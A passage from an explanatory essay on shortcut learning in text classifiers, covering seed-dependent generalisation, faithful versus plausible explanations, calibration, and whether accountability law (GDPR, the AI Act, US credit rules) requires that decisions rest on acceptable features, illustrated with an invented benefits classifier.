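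Their language experiments extended the BERT result to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on labelled examples) 20 times per task. On MNLI the 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from -0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have been little better than choosing at random. MNLI accuracy also correlated weakly with accuracy on most of the other challenge sets, although the correlations reached about 0.4 for spelling errors. Accuracies on different challenge sets were mostly weakly correlated too, so a model that does well on a test of one shortcut may do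 badly on a test of another.

A second task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers computed a difference for each profession, such as

$$\Delta_{\text{doctor}} = \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a woman is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a man is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"})$$

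They then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignores gender should give differences near zero and no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little relation to how well a model did the task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On this task, models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster together, so a developer who downloads a pretrained model may get a stronger or weaker stereotype depending on the random seed used in pretraining.

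Yang and Park (2026) ran a larger experiment on pretraining seeds in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small language models on short strings stating geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then taught each model to compute the angle between two lines that join cities. In each training problem, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The median model scored 89% on new problems of that kind. On problems that mixed cities from both groups, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 best at mixed problems, about as many as expected by chance.

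Yang and Park also tried to repair two weak models using a strong one. Training them to imitate the strong model's outputs left them at about 7%, while training them to copy its internal representation of the text raised them to 28% and 27%. Matching the strong model's answers on ordinary text therefore did not reproduce how it reached them. The task is artificial, and failure on mixed problems does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, but the result is a reason to treat similar outputs as weak evidence of similar rules.

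There is less evidence of this sort on large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and its own comparison used three seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that the fine-tuning seed changed both overall scores and individual predictions on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Changed predictions alone do not show whether the models relied on different features.

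### Do accurate models use the words people expect?

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) directly compared people's expectations with model behaviour in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*. They used Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool a model. Each time writers fooled the model, they explained why the correct label applied and why the model might have gone wrong.

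The researchers turned each explanation into a number for every word of the input, standing for how much the writer expected that word to matter. They did this in three ways:

- The "hard" measure gives a word 1 if it also appears in the explanation and 0 if it does not, ignoring very common words such as "the".
- The "soft" measure takes attribution scores from a second model, which had learned to label the pair and to recognise whether the explanation belonged to it. This can pick up synonyms and paraphrases.
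- The "expert" measure is the share of three of the researchers who thought that the writer considered the word important. They did this for only 60 examples because it took so long.

For the models, they used integrated gradients, which gives each word an attribution score based on how the output responds to it. They ignored the sign of the score, so a word counted as important whether it pushed the model towards the correct label or away from it.

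For each example $i$, let $r_i$ be the correlation between the expected and the actual importance of the words. Some of this correlation could be accidental, for instance if a model gives certain words high scores in every sentence. The researchers therefore computed a second correlation, $r_i'$, using an explanation written for a different example, and subtracted it. With $n$ examples, the alignment score is

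$$\Delta A = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\operatorname{artanh}(r_i) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_i')\big]\right)$$

The function $\operatorname{artanh}$ puts correlations on a scale where averaging them works better, and $\tanh$ converts the result back. An example that correlates at 0.30 with its own explanation and 0.10 with a random one would score about 0.21. A score of zero means the example's own explanation fits the model no better than a random one.

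The study covered eight models, each trained with five random seeds. Six were transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, in smaller "base" and "large" versions. BInferSent uses an older type of network that processes words in sequence, and the last model treats a sentence as a bag of words. Accuracy was low for all the models because people had written the examples to be difficult. Guessing gets about 33%.

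| Model | Accuracy | Alignment, hard measure | Alignment, expert measure (60 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| BInferSent | 40.0% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

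BERT-base had the highest alignment on all three measures and the lowest accuracy of the six transformers. RoBERTa-large was seven points more accurate but had almost no alignment on the hard measure. The base versions generally aligned better than the large ones. But the bag-of-words model had hardly any alignment, so small size alone does not produce it.

Prasad and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and alignment in most comparisons, although these figures might suggest a trade-off. They computed correlations across seeds and across the three rounds in which the dataset was collected. For the 60 examples with expert annotations, accuracy and expert alignment had a correlation of 0.42, but this came entirely from the bag-of-words model, which scored poorly on both. Without it, the correlations for the three measures were -0.09, 0.04 and -0.04. The exception was a correlation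 of 0.39 between hard alignment and accuracy over all the examples that the models got wrong. Alignment also did not predict accuracy on HANS, though one might expect a model that uses the words people name to rely less on word overlap.

This is limited evidence about faithful decisions, because the researchers measured alignment only on examples that the models got wrong. They did this because explanations existed only where a writer had fooled a model, and because they wanted a fair comparison. The worry about shortcuts mostly concerns correct answers reached for bad reasons, and a model may rely on quite different words when it is right.

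The explanations also mix two kinds of expectation. If a writer explains that the model probably chose "contradiction" because it saw the word "not", a model that does rely on "not" as a shortcut will get a higher alignment score, because the writer predicted its behaviour correctly. So BERT-base's score of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for RoBERTa-large, does not show that it makes more faithful decisions.

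The measures are also rough. Word scores from the hard measure had a correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' scores, and those from the soft measure only 0.14. Base models aligned better on all three measures, which makes that finding less likely to be an artifact of one measure. The study best supports the modest claim that accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether a model uses the words people expect.

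### Well-calibrated shortcuts

Calibration might look more promising than accuracy, because a model that depends on a flimsy clue ought to be less sure of itself. Whether it is depends on how often the clue works. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

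Model A has 95% confidence on every review. Its accuracy on the original set is also 95%, so its error there is zero. On the reversed set, its error is 0.90. The formula uses only confidence and correctness, so a shortcut that is reliable on the test data produces a good score.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, found a real case of this. They fine-tuned five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if the three words with the highest attribution scores were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions were shortcut-cued.

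In one example, a model classified a story about the United States seeking reconciliation with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business, when it belonged under world news. Bihani and Rayz attribute the error to words that usually appear with another label.

However, their test counts "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment, much as the strict statistical definition does. They acknowledge that "President" and "Minister" can be genuine signs of world news. The share of AG News predictions that rest on something unacceptable must therefore be lower than 92%, but their method does not measure how much lower.

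They also argue that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their own figures are mixed. On tweets labelled for hate speech, the same five models had similar shares of shortcut-cued predictions, between 92% and 95%, but calibration errors between 0.36 and 0.48. The difference is that shortcuts usually led to the right answer on AG News and often to the wrong one on the tweets. A model can therefore have low calibration error and rely heavily on shortcuts, but the low error isn't a sign that it does.

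### Explanations that are true and explanations that convince

An explanation might reveal which features a model used, even if scores cannot. Researchers want explanations to be both faithful and plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model.

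An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train a separate program on explanations that people wrote, then have it produce similar text for each of a classifier's predictions. The text will probably sound sensible, but nothing in this process makes it reflect how the classifier reached its predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) report in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that researchers working on predictions of reoffending, college admission and credit have shown that unfaithful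 explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

Neither property of an explanation makes the decision itself faithful. The table shows this with the two invented classifiers, which both label as positive a review that praises the actors, calls the film "never dull" and ends with "9/10".

| Explanation | Model B: faithful decision, uses the prose | Model A: shortcut, uses the rating |
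|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | "Positive, because the reviewer praises the acting" | **"Positive, because of the 9/10", which exposes the shortcut** |
| Faithful but not plausible | A display that correctly marks "dull" as important, which looks wrong to readers who overlook "never" | A display that marks only the "9", which readers take for a malfunction because the review is full of praise |
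| Plausible but not faithful | "Positive, because 9 out of 10 is a high score" | **"Positive, because the reviewer praises the acting", which hides the shortcut** |
| Neither | A display that marks random commas | "Positive, because the review is in English" |

The explanation about the acting appears in both columns, but it is true of Model B and false of Model A. Nobody can tell whether it is true just by reading it. The explanation "because of the 9/10" may disappoint the studio, but it lets somebody find the fault and correct it.

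Jacovi and Goldberg think that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. If people already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so they can judge only whether it sounds right. Comparing explanations with the correct labels has a similar defect, because it rewards an account of what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation must also cover the model's mistakes.

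Explanations can help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Testing explanations without human judgement requires some assumption about what it means for a model to reason in a particular way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature, without defending them:

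- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Each assumption has simple counterexamples. Models A and B agree on at least 870 of the 1,000 reviews, but for different reasons. If a test based on the model assumption were applied only to those reviews, it would reject a method that correctly gave the two models different explanations. Similarly, suppose a classifier uses the rating if there is one and the prose if there isn't. Two reviews that are identical except for a final "8/10" can get the same label but need different explanations. Words don't always contribute independently either, since "not"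 and "bad" have an effect in "not bad" that neither has alone.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the case of A and B, where equally good models give the same answer based on different features. It measures this by the overlap between the features that attribution methods rank highest in each model. But it cautions that low overlap does not prove that two models work differently, since the attribution scores may be wrong.

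A faithful explanation also applies only to the model it describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that this model is one arbitrary member of a large set of equally accurate models, and that another training run could produce one with quite different internals. If a developer retrains a classifier, an explanation that was true of the old version may be false of the new one, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

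By 2020, researchers had used tests of this kind mostly to show that one explanation method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. A single counterexample is therefore enough to fail any method. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures that show when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

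They suggest grading faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by region of input, so that users could rely on an explanation for certain kinds of example, or for a single decision, even if the method fails elsewhere. They leave the measures to future work. One difficulty is that what counts as "faithful enough" depends on the use. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate more false explanations than the judge can.

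Their argument is about explanations, but decisions can also be more or less faithful, since a model can rely partly on a shortcut and partly on the intended features. Suppose a Model C follows Model A's rule on a random 60% of reviews and Model B's on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 92\% = 93.8\%$, which falls to $0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 92\% = 39.8\%$ when the ratings are reversed. The drop of 54 points is 60% of the 90 points that Model A loses, so here it measures how much C relies on ratings.

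This kind of average can also hide differences between groups of reviews. A classifier could show the same drop if it used the rating on the 60% of reviews that have one and the prose on the other 40%. Its decisions would then be faithful on all of the unrated reviews but none of the rated ones.

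## The argument from accountability

A model that relies on shortcuts can still label most inputs correctly, so it is fair to ask why anyone should mind how it does so. One answer appeals to accountability, the duty of whoever deploys a system to give reasons for its decisions, have them checked and answer for them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever decides about people owes them reasons they can contest.
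2. The reasons given must be those that produced the decision.
3. A shortcut is not an acceptable reason.
4. So if a system decides by shortcuts, nobody can hold its deployer to account through the system's reasons.

An invented example helps to test this. A benefits office pays an allowance to people who need help with daily tasks. Applicants describe in a letter what they can and cannot do, and a text classifier grants or refuses the claim. The office trained the classifier on 1,000 old letters and officials' decisions on them, all of which were correct. A charity had helped write 400 of the letters. It took on only people who seemed to have strong claims and began every letter with "I write in support of my claim". Officials granted 380 of the charity's 400 claims and 30 of the other 600.

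Suppose the classifier has learned to grant every claim whose letter contains that phrase and to refuse the rest. Its decisions match the officials' on 380 + 570 = 950 letters, so it is 95% accurate. But it refuses all 30 people who had a valid claim and wrote without the charity. A new applicant, Nora, is in the same position. She cannot wash or cook without help, and her letter describes this clearly, but the classifier refuses her claim because the phrase is missing.

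### Testing the premises on Nora's refusal

There is a strong case that the office owes Nora a reason, because she depends on the money, has no other office to apply to, and might have been refused by mistake. If the office tells her it refused her because it thinks she can cook, she can reply with a statement from her carer. The duty doesn't cover every use of a classifier, since a website that sorts film reviews owes nobody an explanation for calling one positive.

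An accuracy figure is no substitute for a reason, because the people who use a model face different risks from the people they use it on. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of credit scoring. The loan officer risks lending to somebody who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate, that she does not deserve. A lender with thousands of loans can accept a known error rate, but an applicant with one loan can't learn from that rate whether her refusal is one of the errors. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which derives decisions from written rules, asks that the person learn not only the reasons but also what the decision-maker assumed and what would reverse the decision.

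Suppose the office writes to Nora that her letter "did not show a need for help with cooking". This explanation is plausible but false. Nora gets a statement from her carer, applies again, and is refused again because the phrase is still missing. She has contested a reason that had no effect on the outcome. The office could instead have an official read her letter afresh and decide her case on its merits. The official's reasons would be the real reasons for the new decision, but they would not show that the classifier's decision was sound.

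The third premise is nearly true by the definition of a shortcut. People can still disagree about whether a particular feature is a shortcut, and about which reasons are acceptable. Even the charity's phrase is evidence, since it indicates that somebody with experience thought the claim was strong. But the allowance is for people who need help with daily tasks, and the phrase's absence doesn't show whether Nora can wash. If the office wants to count a charity's support in an applicant's favour, it can adopt that as a rule and defend it, including to people who live too far away for the charity to help them.

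The conclusion is too strong. If the office truthfully tells Nora that it refused her claim because the phrase was missing, she can object that the missing phrase has nothing to do with her condition. She will probably win, and somebody may then repair the classifier. The system's reasons would have helped her hold the office to account, even though the office could not justify the refusal. The premises therefore support only the narrower conclusion that when a system decides by shortcuts, its deployer cannot defend those decisions by giving the reasons that produced them.

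### Trust in the reasoning and trust in the tests

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe two ways a person can come to trust a model for good reason. They treat trust as a belief that the model will keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race, and hold that trust arises only when the person has something to lose. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's actual ability to keep the contract. An experimenter could check this by secretly making the model worse and seeing whether users trust it less. Users who trusted it because of its polished interface would trust it as much as before.

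Intrinsic trust comes from the way a model decides. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the user's expectations of how such a decision should be made. One expectation they give as an example is that a model should not decide by the number of commas in a text. They compare intrinsic trust to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. A person with no idea how a task should be done cannot have intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. Nora knows what the allowance is for, but a loan applicant may not know which facts about a borrower predict default.

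Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is, in effect, trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if the model can keep the contract and no model could pass the test without that ability.

The evidence needed to trust the benefits classifier depends on the contract. Its 95% accuracy is good evidence that it will usually be right, as long as future letters resemble the old ones, but not that it decides by what applicants can and cannot do. To test that second contract, the office needs letters where the presence of the phrase doesn't match the need for help, which it could get by deleting the phrase from all 1,000 letters. The classifier would then refuse everybody, and its accuracy would fall to 59%, the share of claims that officials had refused.

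In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova (2022) defines accountability as something researchers verify with challenge sets and similar tests, which expose flaws in a model such as reliance on spurious correlations. She places explanation methods in a separate category, transparency, but says they too must be robust and faithful to the model.

Her own work on fact-checking includes a good example of such a test. A fact-checking model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Atanasova and her co-authors removed information from the evidence and asked people whether what remained was enough. In one case they deleted the words qualifying a number. The annotators judged the remaining evidence insufficient, but two of the three models still accepted it. A benefits office could do the same by deleting the passage where an applicant describes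 her needs. If the classifier still grants the claim, that passage was not necessary for its decision.

Atanasova also describes the limits of these tests. Experts who write the examples by hand may not think of every flaw, and examples written to fool a particular model may cover only that model's weaknesses. The tests also rely on a narrower idea of accountability than the argument does, because a developer could run every test and repair every fault without ever giving Nora a reason.

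### Correct answers by luck

Shortcuts are also open to an objection from the theory of knowledge. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that a reliable model may not meet this requirement. His main case is a program that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays and did very well on the usual test data. Its training images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, and the program learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

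Vandenburgh compares this with looking at a clock stuck at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. He also describes a court that has to decide whether the Blue Bus company caused a crash, when the only evidence is that the company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right more often than not in such cases, but the figure has no direct connection to this particular crash. He thinks shortcuts are more like the bus case, because the method itself depends on luck, while the stopped clock is a one-off accident.

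To make the idea of luck more precise, he uses a condition that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it is also true in all similar situations where the person would hold it. Write $w$ for the actual situation, $d$ for the distance between situations and $\epsilon$ for the limit of what counts as similar. A belief $B$ is then safe if

$$B \text{ is true in every } w' \text{ with } d(w, w') < \epsilon \text{ in which the person believes } B$$

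When the classifier correctly granted a claim from one of the charity's clients, the office believed that the client qualified. But the charity misjudged 20 of 400 cases, and the client's letter would have had the same opening if hers had been one of them. The office would then have held the same belief and been wrong, so its belief was not safe.

According to Vandenburgh, this matters because people need knowledge before they can properly stop investigating a question or act on the answer. A court should not fine the bus company based on its market share, and a hospital should not treat patients based on the space above their shoulders. Not all philosophers accept that action requires knowledge. Under computational reliabilism, the main alternative in this debate, people may trust a model if it produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs where they use it.

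The safety condition also allows more than a ban on shortcuts would. Whether an error is "nearby" depends on the surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses can be safe in an ordinary hospital and unsafe in one with many SARS patients, although the model is the same. And a model may process an irrelevant feature without harm. In another of his examples, a model must report whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and the input also contains an irrelevant $y$, which is 0 or 1 as well. It computes

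$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and answers 1 if $z > 0.5$. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3, and when $x$ is 0, so is $z$. The answer is always right. An explanation of the model might fairly mention $y$, but changing $y$ never changes the output, so the model's decisions do not rely on it.

Decisions about people involve a further source of luck. Vandenburgh notes that people may change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works, and that this can make it perform worse. If the benefits office honestly discloses its reasons, applicants will learn to begin their letters with the charity's phrase, and the phrase will stop predicting anything. Applicants who learn that the office looks for evidence that they need help with cooking can supply that too, but such evidence is harder to fake, and an official can check it. A shortcut that anybody can copy is therefore unlikely to stay accurate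 after the disclosure that the first two premises require.

### Reliability without reasons

The best-known objection comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did. He argues that if an opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one, insisting on explanations may harm patients. Reliabilists add that attempts to interpret a model can mislead, so a strange-looking explanation should worry people only if it indicates errors in practice.

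This argument is a strong reply to anyone who demands a full account of a model's workings, but a weaker defence of shortcuts. A randomised trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others to test whether the drug causes recovery. A shortcut can pass the usual accuracy test because that test involves no such intervention. Changing one feature of the letters and seeing what happens to the decisions would be closer to a trial, and a shortcut would fail that test.

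High average accuracy can also hide a complete failure. Vandenburgh observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right about nearly everyone. The benefits classifier is 95% accurate overall but grants none of the valid claims from people who wrote without the charity. Vandenburgh reports that reliabilists ask for more evidence than test accuracy, such as a history of successful use, tests of robustness and the support of experts, because accuracy on test data often overstates accuracy in use. A reliabilist who asked for all of that would probably reject the benefits classifier too.

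Suppose, though, that a classifier passed every such test and still gave no reasons. London's argument would then be a good argument for using it to help choose a treatment, where doctor and patient both want the best result and the patient can decline. It would be weaker in Nora's case, because she disputes a decision that the office made against her, and being told that the office is nearly always right doesn't give her any grounds for the decision that she could challenge.

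### A double standard for machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* whether critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and officials may be unaware of what influenced them and may make up a respectable reason afterwards. Society still accepts explanations based on what a person believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at a similar level should be enough for algorithms.

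The argument from accountability requires the stated reason for a decision to be real and relevant. It does not require a complete causal history, which would be unfair to demand. Officials already face a version of this requirement. In English administrative law, for example, a court can quash a decision that rested on an irrelevant consideration. If an official admitted to refusing every letter without the phrase "I write in support of my claim", nobody would defend the refusals by saying that human minds are opaque.

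It is easier to catch a classifier using a shortcut than an official, which is some reason to expect more of the classifier. An auditor can run the same letter through the classifier with and without a particular phrase as many times as necessary, whereas an official who has read the letter once will remember it. Officials also have different quirks, so an applicant who is unlucky with one may do better on appeal, but a single classifier applies the same shortcut to everybody.

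The objection does succeed against a blanket preference for human decisions. If officials rely on applicants' handwriting or accents more than a classifier relies on stray phrases, replacing the classifier with officials would make the decisions less faithful.

### Records, audits and liability

The strongest objection to the argument is that accountability may not require the model's reasons. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. They instead propose cryptographic methods that let an organisation commit to a decision rule in advance, without being able to change it secretly, and later prove that it applied the rule to each person without revealing the rule. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) describe an internal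 audit that continues throughout a system's development, with documents at each stage recording who decided what and which risks they tested for.

Some people who oversee such systems may also not need reasons for individual decisions. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, give the example of a regulator who only needs to know whether a model performs about equally well for two groups. The regulator can check this without learning what caused any single decision.

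These methods still need a standard to check the system against. The benefits office could prove that it applied the same rule to every letter, including Nora's, which it refused. Kroll and colleagues recognise that consistency is not enough, and also want designers to make it possible to verify standards such as non-discrimination. Comparing groups has a similar weakness, since the classifier might be 95% accurate for both men and women while refusing every valid claim from people without the charity's help. An auditor would find this only by comparing people with and without that help, or by testing the phrase directly. In either case, the auditor has already decided that the phrase is a bad reason for a refusal.

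So audits can replace the first two premises, but not the third. An auditor can find the shortcut, a court can award compensation, and an appeal official can decide the case again, all without the office giving any applicant the classifier's real reasons. This is still accountability, and for mass decisions with small stakes it may be the better form. But it depends on somebody having the money and access to investigate, whereas an applicant who is given the real reasons can start a challenge herself.

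### European law: an explanation of what happened

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains much of the first two premises. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

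The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information indicated very good credit and so did not match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

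The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It based this on the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use properly without first understanding the reasons. If the score CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain how it had reached the score behind the refusal. This holding is very close to the second premise.

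The Court also said that the explanation has to be usable, so an organisation cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a statement about the decision's reliance on those data. Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right to an explanation. An organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

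The judgment does not require the principles applied to be good. On its reasoning, the benefits office might well satisfy Article 15 by telling Nora that the classifier would have granted her claim if her letter had begun with the charity's phrase. She could then contest the refusal, but the GDPR does not specify which reasons should persuade the person who reviews it.

Article 22 does restrict some features. It bars automated decisions based on sensitive categories of data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person gives explicit consent or there is a substantial public interest. In Nora's case this restricts the intended feature, since the allowance concerns her health, but not the shortcut. The GDPR's general principles also require personal data to be relevant to the purpose for which an organisation processes it. This is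 closer to a rule about acceptable reasons, but it is less clear how it would apply to individual phrases in a letter that the office has to read anyway.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output demand an explanation, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions where a human had the final say. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

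Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in the package. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, but the right it grants depends on the high-risk classification, which is in the same chapter as the postponed rules, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. Once it applies, Article 86 will require an explanation of the decision but will not require the decision to be based on acceptable features.

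### American law: the real reason, even if it seems odd

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The lender must either state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

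Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list it in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that scored written applications by a stray phrase would therefore have to disclose the phrase, but these rules would not require it to stop using the phrase.

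The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued guidance on how this applies to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking a reason on the Bureau's sample form when the real reason was not listed. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents.

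The Act, the regulation and its commentary still bind lenders without the withdrawn circulars. The Bureau's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), does not dispute what any of the withdrawn documents said. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, by America's Credit Unions, reports that the notice also states that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". In the meantime the Bureau will not enforce or rely on the circulars, but consumers' lawyers can still try to. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) has published advice on using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

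American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex or several other characteristics, even when these predict default. Otherwise, the main legal test is whether a factor is predictive. For example, Regulation B lets lenders use an applicant's age in a scoring system under certain conditions, one of which is that the system is statistically sound. A system that relies on a shortcut can meet that condition as long as the shortcut still correlates with default.

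The explanation rules on both sides of the Atlantic therefore support the duties to give reasons and to give the real ones, but they do not establish the third premise as a general rule. Legislators have banned or restricted particular features and left the rest to whoever hears the complaint, so Nora's right to know about the phrase is much clearer than her right to a decision that ignores it.

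## Whose expectations set the standard

Nora can win an appeal only if whoever hears it agrees that a missing phrase is a bad reason to refuse an allowance. Researchers often put the standard more loosely and say that a model should rely on the features people expect. That can mean three things:

- Use: the features people would use if they did the task themselves.
- Prediction: the features people think the model will use.
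- Acceptance: the features people accept as legitimate grounds for the decision, even if they would never have thought of them.

How a person would decide, how they expect a system to decide, and what they would accept as a good reason can all differ. A tired benefits official might start granting every letter that contains the charity's phrase, and a charity worker who has seen enough decisions might predict that the classifier does the same, even if neither thinks the phrase is a good reason. A lawyer with 10,000 emails to search would not count how often each pair of people wrote to each other, but she might accept that count as a reason for choosing which emails to read first.

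Prediction is useful to the people who work with a model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues hold that the point of trusting a system is to anticipate what it will do. They imagine a model that does no better than guessing overall but is right more often about some groups of people than others. An explanation that reveals this helps users decide when to rely on the model, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. But people can predict a decision without agreeing with it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw images designed to fool image classifiers. For most of the images, they could guess well above chance which label a computer would choose. If prediction set the standard, a classifier that reads only the score at the end of a film review would meet it, because its decisions are very easy to predict.

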